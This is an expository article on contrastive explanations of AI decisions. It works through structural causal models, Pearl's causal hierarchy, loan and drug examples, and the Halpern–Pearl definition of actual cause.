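# Contrastive Explanations of AI Decisions with Structural Causal Models

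## What a contrastive question asks, and what a structural causal model contains

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?" by citing something that made the difference between the two. When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know why it refused rather than approved, and a good answer identifies what separated this application from a successful one. Philosophers developed the theory of such explanations mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, with human actions and everyday events in mind. Researchers later took it up in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Explanations also matter legally. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADO* that the European Union's AI Act contains an article on a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

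To claim that something made the difference is to say that the outcome would have been different without it. Anyone who makes such a claim needs a way to work out what would have happened, and structural causal models (SCMs) provide one. An SCM is a set of variables, each with an equation that describes how its value depends on its direct causes and on background factors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did more than anyone else to develop the framework.

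### Fact and foil

The standard illustration of a contrastive question is a story about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. Someone asks Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies: "Because that's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in his 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*. According to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a priest puts the question in Garfinkel's version, while in others a reporter or a jailer does. (The exchange almost certainly never happened. Sutton wrote in his autobiography that he had never said the line.)

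The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than corner shops. His answer is true and cites a real cause, but it takes for granted what puzzled the priest, that Sutton was going to rob something. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, reports that Garfinkel concluded that people always explain an event together with what he called a "definite space of alternatives to it".

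Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the fact (P) and the outcome they contrast it with the foil (Q). Sutton and the priest agree on the fact but have different foils in mind, so Sutton's correct answer is useless to the priest. Tim Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covers more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its major findings is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they don't state Q.

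Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners infer an unspoken foil, using 200 people and fifteen short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. "Why did Sally open the window?" might mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning", or it might mean "why Sally, rather than someone else?" One group of participants picked the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. For the same scenarios, three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead tracked the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations about what could happen next. The three measures overlap heavily, so the lead is less clear than it looks from the correlations, though the order was the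 same in a second analysis of the raw choices.

Besch and Gerstenberg also ran the task on four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the foil most popular among humans in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in five or six. The models' choices of foil also fitted poorly with their own judgments about what could have happened. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil outright.

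An explicit foil changes what belongs in the answer. Miller gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph as a crow. If asked only why it chose that label, a program might highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, all of which contributed to it. But someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Magpies also have beaks and feathers, so those features explain nothing here, and the useful answer is that a magpie would have had white patches. If the question is instead why a crow rather than a bat, the beak and feathers become relevant again, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same.

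### Lipton's Difference Condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this observation into a rule he called the Difference Condition. Under this rule, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. The explanation therefore combines something present for the fact (P) with something missing for the foil (Q).

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates the rule with two men, Smith and Jones. Smith has paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain the contrast. Lipton also borrows a case about a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It cannot explain why the famine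 struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought, but the government's failure to store food may. Both explanations can be correct because they address different contrasts.

Contrastive explanations are short because they leave out the causes that the two cases share. An event has an enormous number of causes. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, the causes of a barn fire include a dropped cigarette, but also the oxygen in the air, the dryness of the hay and the absence of sprinklers. Hesslow observed that most barns have oxygen, dry hay and no sprinklers, and do not burn. Compared with those barns, the only difference is the cigarette. The explainer does not need to list the shared causes or even know them. According to Miller's survey, this matches what people want, since they rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two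 selected causes.

Lipton thought contrastive explanations had advantages besides brevity. A full explanation in the older philosophical sense lists conditions that together guarantee the event, and nobody can produce such a list for almost any event outside a laboratory. A difference does guarantee the event, or nearly so, if everything the two cases share stays fixed. Lipton called this "sufficiency on the cheap". The short answer can also be more useful. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete causal account of the smoke would include the fuel, the ignition and much else that the car needs to run, and an owner who removed one of those causes might just stop the engine. An answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" leads the owner to the fault.

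The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are not special. He read "why P rather than Q?" as an ordinary question about a conjunction, "why P and not Q?", which one answers by explaining P and noting that P rules Q out. Lipton's reply seems decisive on at least one point. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude, where he does particularly well. This may explain why he beat Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he beat Williams, another high-altitude specialist. Johnson's victory ruled out both rivals equally, so on Temple's reading anything that explained one contrast should also explain the other.

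David Lewis offered a closer rival. In *Causal Explanation*, he held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. To explain why P happened rather than Q, he asked for a part of P's history that would not have been part of Q's, had Q occurred. His example was that he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Lipton objected that this answer passes Lewis's test even if Oxford had invited him too, in which case it explains nothing. The Difference Condition correctly rejects the answer in that case, because it requires that there be no corresponding invitation from Oxford.

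Lipton acknowledged gaps in the condition. His statement of it relies on the word "corresponding", but he had no general rule for telling which absences count. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. A gap that matters more for AI is that the condition works best with two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. If we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer, so the comparison has to be with something that did not happen.

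A refused loan application is usually like the thermometer. There is no closely matching applicant who was approved, so the explanation has to compare the actual case with a hypothetical one. This requires a way to compute the hypothetical case, including knowing what changes in it and what stays fixed.

### The parts of a structural causal model

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan example small enough to check by hand. An applicant has an annual salary of 75,000 dollars and a bank balance of 25,000 dollars. In the world of the example, people save 30 percent of their salary, give or take something personal. Written as an SCM, with all amounts in dollars, that world looks like this:

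> salary := U₁
>
> balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂

Salary and balance are the model's ordinary (endogenous) variables, whose values are determined inside the model. U₁ and U₂ are background factors (exogenous variables), whose values come from outside it and stand for whatever it leaves out. U₁ covers everything that determines a person's salary, and U₂ covers the reasons people on the same pay have different balances, such as thrift, an inheritance or an unexpected repair bill. A full specification often adds a probability distribution describing how the background factors vary across a population.

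The general form of an equation is

> Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ within the model and fᵢ is some function. An analyst can draw the same structure as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the graph has one arrow between the ordinary variables, from salary to balance. The graph shows which variables depend directly on which, and leaves out by how much.

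*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) points out that the sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left, and this direction is part of the model's content. As arithmetic, the second equation can be rearranged to salary = (balance − U₂) / 0.3. As a causal claim, the rearranged version is absurd, since paying money into an account does not bring about a raise.

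If the arrows never form a loop, the background factors settle everything else. Fix U₁ and U₂, and the equations have exactly one solution, a property that *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) includes in its review of the framework. In the loan example the calculation also runs backwards. Anyone who knows the equations and the applicant's figures can recover the applicant's background factors:

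> U₁ = 75,000
>
> U₂ = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500

This applicant has 2,500 dollars more in the bank than the salary alone would suggest. The backward step, from observed values to background values, is not always possible. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are invertible, meaning each set of observed values fits only one set of background values, and that no unrecorded common cause links the variables. When the step is possible, it identifies what is particular to this person. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the background factors as the link between the real world and a parallel, hypothetical one. Every hypothetical case keeps the applicant's extra 2,500 dollars, which makes it a case about the same applicant and not another person on a different salary.

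An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

The intervention do(salary = 80,000) replaces the first equation with salary := 80,000 and leaves the second equation and U₂ = 2,500 unchanged, so the balance becomes 0.3 × 80,000 + 2,500 = 26,500. The intervention do(balance = 30,000), which could represent a relative paying money into the account, instead replaces the second equation with balance := 30,000. The salary remains 75,000 because balance does not affect salary in the model. However, learning that a stranger has 30,000 dollars in the bank would be a reason to guess at a higher salary. This difference between observing a value and setting it separates the first two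 levels of Pearl's three-level ranking of knowledge: association (which values occur together), intervention and counterfactuals.

An SCM can be wrong. The 30 percent is a stipulation here, but in a real application both the number and the arrow would be claims about how people save, and either could be false. Once somebody has written the equations down, though, the question of what would have happened has a definite answer that others can check and dispute.

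### The decision model and the world

So far the bank has not appeared. Its software approves a loan when salary plus five times balance reaches 225,000. For this applicant the sum is

> 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000

which falls 25,000 short, so the system refuses. This rule is the decision model, a fixed function that takes two numbers and returns a decision. The SCM for salary and balance is a causal model of the world, and it describes how those two numbers come about. One could attach the bank's rule to the SCM as a third equation and draw a single graph, with arrows from salary and from balance to the decision. There is still good reason to keep the two apart, since the bank wrote its rule and can look it up, whereas the equation for savings is a hypothesis about human behaviour.

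They also answer different questions. "Why did the system refuse me rather than approve me?" is about the bank's rule and the numbers that went into it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) interprets the question as asking which inputs caused the system to make its decision. The explanation has to account for the decision, not the score behind it. If the balance had been 20,000, the sum would have dropped by another 25,000, but the decision would have been the same. "Why is my balance 25,000 rather than 30,000?" is about salary and saving. The bank's formula is not part of the answer, because doubling the bank's threshold would lead to many more refusals without changing anyone's balance.

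The two models also differ in what an analyst can do with them. Anyone who can run the decision model can intervene on its inputs directly. Setting the salary to 80,000 and leaving the balance at 25,000 gives a sum of 205,000. In the world of the example, an actual raise to 80,000 also lifts the balance to 26,500, so the sum becomes 80,000 + 5 × 26,500 = 212,500. Both sums lead to a refusal, but they differ by 7,500, and "if my salary were 80,000" describes both cases equally well. The gap arises because the decision model has no equation connecting its inputs, so it accepts any pair of numbers, including pairs that no real applicant is likely to have.

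To avoid confusing the number in the input field with the applicant's real salary, an analyst can treat them as two separate variables, which normally have the same value. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) describes earlier work that formally distinguishes the features fed to a model from the true values of those features. Typing in 80,000 is then a valid intervention on the input field, and it correctly shows how the software responds, but it doesn't change the applicant's real salary. Separating the variables also lets an analyst study the software without knowing how the real features affect one another, which nobody knows in most applications.

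People get confused when they read a result about the input field as a result about the salary. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), explainable AI by default explains the model, not the world, and this leads to errors. One such error is a correct account of causes inside the model that wrongly implies the same causes operate outside it. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) reaches a compatible but less sweeping conclusion. The effect of changing a model's input does not in general indicate a real-life cause, but it does under certain conditions, which the paper sets out.

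The mistake can make a feature's effect seem larger or smaller than it is, as Flaxman and colleagues show with small artificial SCMs in which the true effects are known. In one of them, a feature is a consequence of the outcome that the model predicts, as a symptom is a consequence of a disease. A standard method for scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction rated this feature as important, although changing it would not change the outcome. In another, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. The same method gave the first feature a low score, although changing it would have a large effect on the outcome.

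The second mistake can occur in the loan example. Suppose the bank's formula used the balance alone and ignored the salary field. An analyst could then type in a thousand different salaries and never see the decision change. Yet a large enough raise would still get the loan approved, because it would increase the applicant's savings. The analyst's runs would reliably show how the software behaves, but they could not reveal the 30 percent figure, which is a fact about how people save.

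## Why descriptive knowledge cannot answer questions about what would have happened

A bank with records on millions of customers can easily work out how savings vary with salary and predict a new customer's balance quite well. But it could not work out from the records alone what would happen to people's balances if their pay went up. It would be even less able to work out what a particular applicant's balance would have been on a higher salary. More records wouldn't help, because the problem is the kind of information they contain.

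### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The examples here come from Pearl (2019), *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*.

| Level | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | P(y \| x) | How likely is y among the cases where X is x? | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? |
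| 2. Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How likely is y if we set X to x? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| 3. Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. How likely is it that Y would have been y if X had been x? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

A shop's sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. Someone who asks what will happen if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste is asking about an intervention. The old data may include days when the price was that high, but whatever made it high on those days may also have affected what people bought. Pearl's example of a counterfactual is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given that he left after two years and earns what he does now.

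In the counterfactual expression P(yₓ | x′, y′), yₓ is the value Y would take if X were set to x, while x′ and y′ are the values X and Y actually took. The expression therefore covers two situations, the actual one and a hypothetical one. The do-notation can't do this, because in P(y | do(x), z), z is observed after the intervention and so belongs to the same situation as y.

Information at a higher level can also be used to answer questions at lower levels. For example, anyone who could answer every counterfactual question about the price of toothpaste could also say what doubling the price would do. But lower-level information is not enough to answer higher-level questions. This matters for contrastive explanation because "Why did the system refuse me rather than approve me?" is about a decision that has already been made, so any claim about what made the difference is counterfactual.

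### A drug that seems to save lives

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invented a medical example in which one can calculate the answers at all three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and is fatal to the rest:

| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
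|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 75% | 0% | 30% |

Doctors cannot see who is resistant. They can see high blood pressure, which 95 percent of resistant patients have and nobody else does. They give the drug to 90 percent of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 patients, the model gives these average numbers:

| | Treated | Untreated |
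|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 (all live) | 350 (245 live, 105 die) |
| Not resistant | 750 (all die) | 6,750 (2,025 live, 4,725 die) |

An analyst has only the hospital's records, which don't mention resistance. They show that 2,150 of the 2,900 treated patients lived (74 percent), compared with 2,270 of the 7,100 untreated patients (32 percent). The drug seems to more than double a patient's chance of survival.

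Suppose a health official orders the drug for everybody. Only the 2,500 resistant patients live, so survival is 25 percent. If the official bans the drug instead, 1,750 resistant and 2,250 other patients live, so survival is 40 percent. On average, the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points.

The records mislead because 74 percent of the treated patients are resistant, against 5 percent of the untreated. A comparison of the two groups mostly picks up who was resistant to begin with. The official's order replaces the equation for treatment with a constant, so treatment no longer depends on blood pressure and the two things come apart. (The doctors, incidentally, are doing well. Their practice keeps 4,420 of the 10,000 alive, more than either blanket policy would.)

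A relative of a patient who died untreated might ask whether the drug would have saved them. Of the 4,830 patients who died untreated, the drug would have saved only the 105 who were resistant, about 2 percent. Bareinboim and colleagues also look at the untreated patients who lived. Only 11 percent of them would have lived with the drug, so withholding it saved the great majority.

Survival with the drug is therefore 74 percent, 25 percent or 2 percent, depending on the question. The drug acts the same way in each case, but each answer is an average over a different set of people: respectively, those the doctors chose to treat, the whole population, and those who went untreated and died. Resistance is common in the first set and very rare in the last. The relative should hear the 2 percent figure, which nobody could get by counting survivors in the records.

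### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the problem in the invented example arises for almost any SCM, a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost any SCM, there is another that matches it on everything at a lower level but differs from it at a higher one. Answering a question at one level therefore generally takes information from that level or above.

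"Almost any" has an exact meaning here. For a fixed, finite list of variables, each with finitely many possible values, every loop-free SCM assigns a probability to each counterfactual statement. These probabilities can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space. The exceptional SCMs, for which two levels coincide, take up no volume in that space, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. An SCM picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, therefore has zero probability of being an exception.

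In exceptional cases, experimental results do determine the answers to counterfactual questions. In one such case, X is the result of a coin flip and Y copies X. An experimenter who sets X finds that Y matches it every time, so in any individual case Y would have matched whatever value X had taken. Observational records alone, however, never determine experimental results. For any model whose variables affect one another, one can write a rival model that generates exactly the same records, but in which a single hidden factor produces all the variables and none affects any other.

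"Almost any" refers to the models one could write down, not the systems people encounter. An engineered device can easily be an exception, and a lot of decision software is.

What counts as zero volume depends on how one measures volume, but Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the theorem that uses a topological notion of smallness instead. Their version implies that any assumption that would generally let a researcher derive counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is impossible to verify statistically. The problem remains even if the researcher knows the order in which the variables take their values.

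Causal conclusions from records are still possible, but they need an assumption from outside the records. Suppose the analyst in the drug example knows that blood pressure is the only thing that guides the doctors, whose choices are otherwise random. The analyst can then compare patients with the same blood pressure and weight each group by its size. Pearl gives the formula for this:

> P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

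Here z stands for blood pressure. All the treated patients with high blood pressure live, and they represent 23.75 percent of the population. Of the treated patients without it, 1.64 percent live, and they represent the other 76.25 percent. The sum is

> 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

which is the survival rate under the official's order, worked out without anybody giving the order. The calculation is only as good as the assumption, though. If the doctors also had some other way to guess who was resistant, the formula could give a wrong figure, and nothing in the records need reveal the error.

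### Why experiments do not settle individual cases

Even a good experiment does not in general answer questions about what would have happened in a particular case, and two small models are enough to prove it. People often reduce the three levels to two, correlation and causation, and suppose that a good enough experiment answers any causal question.

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies. A fair coin decides X. A second fair coin, U, is a background factor that nobody can observe, and it is independent of the first. The models differ only in the equation for Y:

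> Model A: Y := U
>
> Model B: Y := X xor U

The operation xor gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The drug does nothing in Model A, whereas in Model B its effect depends on U:

| | Model A, no drug | Model A, drug | Model B, no drug | Model B, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| U = 1 | dies | dies | dies | lives |

Observation cannot distinguish the two models. In both, half of the patients take the drug. Half of those who take it die, and so do half of those who don't, so each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4.

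Experiments cannot distinguish Model A from Model B either. If a researcher gives everyone the drug, half die in both models, although those who die have U = 1 in Model A and U = 0 in Model B. If the researcher withholds the drug from everyone, half die in both models again. Setting Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, and setting both X and Y reveals nothing because the researcher has then fixed every observable variable.

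A patient who took the drug and died has X = 1 and Y = 1. In Model A, U must be 1, so Y would still have been 1 without the drug and the patient would have died anyway. In Model B, 1 = 1 xor U, so U must be 0. Without the drug, Y would have been 0 xor 0 = 0, and the patient would have lived. The probability that this patient would have survived without the drug is therefore 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B, although the two models make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment.

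In Model B the drug kills half the population and saves the other half, and the two effects cancel out in every average. A trial can't reveal this because no patient is in both arms. Bareinboim and colleagues, who use an equivalent pair of models adapted from Pearl, observe that the best explanation of the death may be completely different in the two models. In Model B the patient died rather than lived because of the drug, while in Model A the drug made no difference.

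Experiments can sometimes narrow the range in which a counterfactual probability must lie, but here the range is still 0 to 1. If someone invented a test for U, a trial that reported results separately for each value of U would distinguish the models. But each group could contain another hidden factor, which would raise the same question again.

### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Someone who has the full SCM, with its equations and the probabilities of its background factors, can work out any counterfactual. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

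1. Infer the background factors from everything known about the actual case, including how it turned out.
2. Intervene, by replacing the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Predict the outcome by solving the changed equations with the background factors from step 1.

For the patient who took the drug and died in Model B, step 1 gives U = 0, step 2 sets X to 0, and step 3 gives Y = 0. In the loan example, step 1 is the backward calculation of the applicant's extra 2,500 dollars. In both cases the evidence fits only one set of background values, so the answer is certain.

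The evidence often fits more than one possibility. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, a patient who went untreated and died could be one of the 105 resistant patients who died or one of the 4,725 who died and were not resistant. Step 1 therefore puts the probability that this patient was resistant at 105 / 4,830, or about 2 percent, compared with 25 percent in the whole population. Step 2 sets treatment to "yes". In step 3, resistant patients live and the others die, so the chance that the drug would have saved this patient is also about 2 percent.

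Step 1 distinguishes a counterfactual from a prediction about an intervention. An analyst who skipped it would get the population figure of 25 percent, which answers the health official's question. The procedure also holds the background factors fixed while it changes an equation, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps the equations and changes the background factors.

The first step requires the model's equations. A causal diagram with the right probabilities is enough to predict the average effects of interventions, but it does not determine which individuals respond in which way. According to Pearl, only a model built on functional relations can therefore answer counterfactual questions.

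### Knowing that and knowing why

Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, approach the same topic from logic. They ask what kind of knowledge a system needs to predict the effect of an intervention, and base their answer on Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why it is so. In Aristotle's example, heavenly bodies that don't twinkle are close to us, and planets don't twinkle, so planets are close. This reasoning is a good way to find out that the planets are close, but it doesn't explain why they are, because their closeness causes the steady light.

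Eelink and colleagues formalize this using what they call a causal system, which consists of a set of causal rules, a set of external premises that need no explanation, and a set of observations. The system provides knowledge that something is true if it holds in every situation compatible with all three. It provides knowledge of why it is true only if the conclusion follows from the external premises and rules that run from cause to effect, without the observations.

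The burning houses show why the external premises matter. Two houses stand side by side. A fire can start in either one, and if one burns, the other catches fire. Now imagine that both houses are burning although no fire ever started. Every rule holds in this situation, since each house is burning because the other one is. An earlier logical theory of causation by Alexander Bochman, on which Eelink and colleagues build, allows it. So do the equations of an SCM once they contain a loop:

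> fire₁ := start₁ or fire₂
>
> fire₂ := start₂ or fire₁

If no fire starts in either house, the equations have two solutions, one with both houses safe and one with both burning. Eelink and colleagues rule out the second by requiring every chain of explanation to begin with an external premise, in this case that a fire started in one of the houses. If the system then observes that the first house is burning, it can conclude that a fire started in one of the two. But this is only knowledge that a fire started, because the reasoning goes from the effect back to its cause.

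They use a garden sprinkler to show how the two kinds of knowledge lead to different predictions. A weather sensor usually turns the sprinkler on in sunshine and rarely under cloud, and rain or the sprinkler can make a nearby road slippery. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is off has a reason to expect cloud, and with it rain. Someone who switches it off by hand learns nothing about the weather. The chance of a slippery road is 0.324 in the first case and 0.216 in the second. (The paper prints 0.432 for the first, but its own formula and inputs give 0.324.)

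Pearl's levels classify questions, and Eelink and colleagues add a test of whether an answer explains anything. A conclusion can be true, well supported and useful for prediction and still fail that test. Their larger claim is that only knowledge-why allows a system to predict interventions, but most of this conclusion already follows from their explicit assumption that the effects of an intervention travel only from causes to effects. They also leave counterfactuals out of their theory, so it stops at Pearl's second level.

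Pearl has a separate argument for causal explanations, based on the people who receive them. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he argues against the view that all knowledge lies in the data. He says that learning from data alone is too slow when data are scarce, as they were when Covid-19 broke out, and that a machine must store its knowledge in a form that supports the questions people will put to it. His argument about explanation is that people will use the machine's results to judge policies, make personal decisions and assign blame, however the machine arrived at them. Because people organise what they know about the world by cause and effect, the machine's conclusions have to be expressed in terms of cause and effect too.

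Pearl makes this argument in a paragraph and cites no experiments for it, although it fits the findings of Miller's survey on how people explain things. The argument concerns only the form of the answer, so it would apply even if statistics could answer every question. It is incomplete for the same reason, because an explanation needs causal knowledge behind it as well as causal words. An analyst who compared 74 percent with 32 percent might well write "This drug saves lives", which is in causal language but would be deadly as advice to treat everybody.

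Pearl's 2019 article concludes that machine learning systems based only on associations cannot reason about new actions or give causal explanations. This conclusion does not apply to systems that run experiments or learn from text in which people describe their experiments and causal beliefs, because such systems have more than associations to work with.

### Doubts about counterfactuals and about the hierarchy

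The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that most causal inference should do without counterfactuals. Dawid (2000) points out in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Nobody can therefore check a model's assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on them. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for working out the likely effects of a treatment. Dawid (2014) recommends an approach that needs only a small extension of ordinary statistics, with no potential responses or deterministic equations.

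Models A and B illustrate the strength of this position. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the chance of death with it and without it. Both chances are one half in both models, so the choice between the models does not affect the decision. No trial could show which model is correct, either.

The usual reply is that people also ask about the past, and sometimes have to. Pearl's example is a civil court, which holds a defendant responsible if the injury would probably not have happened but for the defendant's action. The court can't replace this question with one about the next case, and neither can a refused applicant who asks what made the difference. Dawid's claim in 2000 was about the effects of causes that someone applies, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But the reply doesn't address the worry about testing. Ibeling and Icard's result supports Dawid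 on this point, and where nobody knows the equations, a precise counterfactual probability may depend on little more than the modeller's choice.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes nearly the opposite complaint in his 2019 Boston Review piece on *The Book of Why*, a popular book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. He accepts counterfactuals but denies that they form a separate level. If you are holding a precious glass lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around your head, you could let go of the lamp and swat the fly, but you hold on because you know the lamp would shatter. Afterward, you must also accept that the lamp would have shattered if you had let go. In Maudlin's view, anyone who can reason about interventions is therefore already reasoning about counterfactuals.

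Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He agreed that interventions can be described in terms of counterfactuals, but said they don't have to be. For questions about averages in a population, erasing arrows in a diagram is enough, and a randomised trial can check the result. But some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death, cannot be expressed in do-notation.

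The lamp is a special case because a glass lamp dropped on stone shatters every time. It resembles the model in which Y copies X, where experiments do settle counterfactuals. With the patient in Models A and B, someone could know the result of every possible experiment on the drug and still not know whether this patient would have lived without it. Maudlin is right that anyone who reasons about what their own action would do in a single case is committed to a counterfactual. But the two kinds of knowledge still differ, because most experiments supply only averages.

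### What running the decision model can settle

A deterministic decision model is like the lamp as far as its output goes. The same input always produces the same output, so no hidden factor could make a second run differ from the first. Anyone with access to the bank's software can find out whether it would have approved the application if the salary field had contained 90,000 and the balance field had stayed at 25,000 by entering those numbers. The software refuses, because salary plus five times balance is 215,000, which is less than the required 225,000.

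That run is an experiment, but it also answers the counterfactual question about the earlier decision. Pearl argues that trials can't answer such questions because we can't go back and rerun them on the same people without the drug, but we can do this with software. Dawid's objection doesn't apply here either, because we can observe the hypothetical output. If the software draws random numbers as it runs, they are a background factor, so the second run has to use the same ones. Some researchers doubt that this sort of explanation needs an SCM.

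The bank's log of past decisions is a worse source than the software itself because it covers only the applications people sent in, which may never have included one with a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 25,000.

Queries to the software still leave out how a real raise would affect savings, and here that effect changes the decision. If the applicant had actually earned 90,000, their balance would have risen to 29,500 and the sum to 237,500, so the software would have approved the loan. If savings did not depend on salary, it would have refused the loan even at that salary. The software gives the same response to any given query in both cases, so queries cannot show whether savings depend on salary.

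An experiment would come closer to showing what would have happened. Suppose a researcher gave randomly chosen people a raise of 15,000 dollars and found that their balances went up by 4,500 dollars on average. That average would result if everyone saved 30 percent of the raise, but also if half of them saved 9,000 dollars and the other half saved nothing. In the second case, an applicant from the half who saved nothing would still have been refused.

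## How to decide which features caused a decision

The simplest way to find out whether a feature caused a decision is to ask whether the decision would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It is easy to run on software, but it fails whenever something else would have led to the same decision.

### Two refusals

An applicant with a low income and high debts applies to two banks. Both banks refuse anyone who has either problem, but their software works differently. One bank has a one-stage system that considers both features together. If L = 1 stands for a low income, D = 1 for high debts and R = 1 for a refusal, its rule is

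> R := L or D

The other bank has a two-stage system. A filter rejects everyone with a low income (F = 1). A second stage then looks at the debts of the people who got past the filter, and rejects those who owe too much (S = 1):

> F := L
>
> S := D and not F
>
> R := F or S

Both banks refuse the applicant. If the applicant had a better income, both would still refuse because of the debts, though the two-stage bank would do so at the second stage instead of at the filter. If the debts were lower, both would still refuse because of the income. The but-for test therefore implies that neither feature caused either refusal, even though nothing else counted against the applicant.

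One could try to repair the test by changing several features at once. If both features had been better, both banks would have approved the loan, so under the repaired test the income and the debts together caused the rejection. That seems right for the one-stage system, but it is wrong for the two-stage system, where the filter had already rejected the application and the debts were never checked. An analyst could not discover this by trying different inputs, because the two systems give the same decision for every applicant and differ only in the steps between input and decision.

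Philosophers call the one-stage pattern overdetermination and the two-stage pattern pre-emption. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual counterfactual explanations of AI decisions miss both because they rely on but-for reasoning.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a more careful test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The idea is to apply the but-for test while keeping some of the other facts as they were. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. In a particular case, described by an SCM without loops, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. (X can be one variable or several.)

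1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

For the two refusals, the definition gives these results:

| System | Candidate cause | Variables kept at their actual values | Refusal if the candidate changes? | Actual cause? |
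|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | L = 1 | None, or D = 1 | Yes | No |
| One-stage | D = 1 | None, or L = 1 | Yes | No |
| One-stage | L = 1 and D = 1 | None | No | Yes |
| Two-stage | L = 1 | S = 0 | No | Yes |
| Two-stage | D = 1 | Any choice | Yes | No |

In the two-stage system, the second stage did not in fact reject this applicant, so S = 0. If we hold S at 0 and suppose a better income, F becomes 0, and so does R, which is "F or S". The low income therefore passes the test. The debts can't pass, because the low income triggers the filter whatever else we hold fixed. The income and debts together fail the third condition, since the income is enough by itself.

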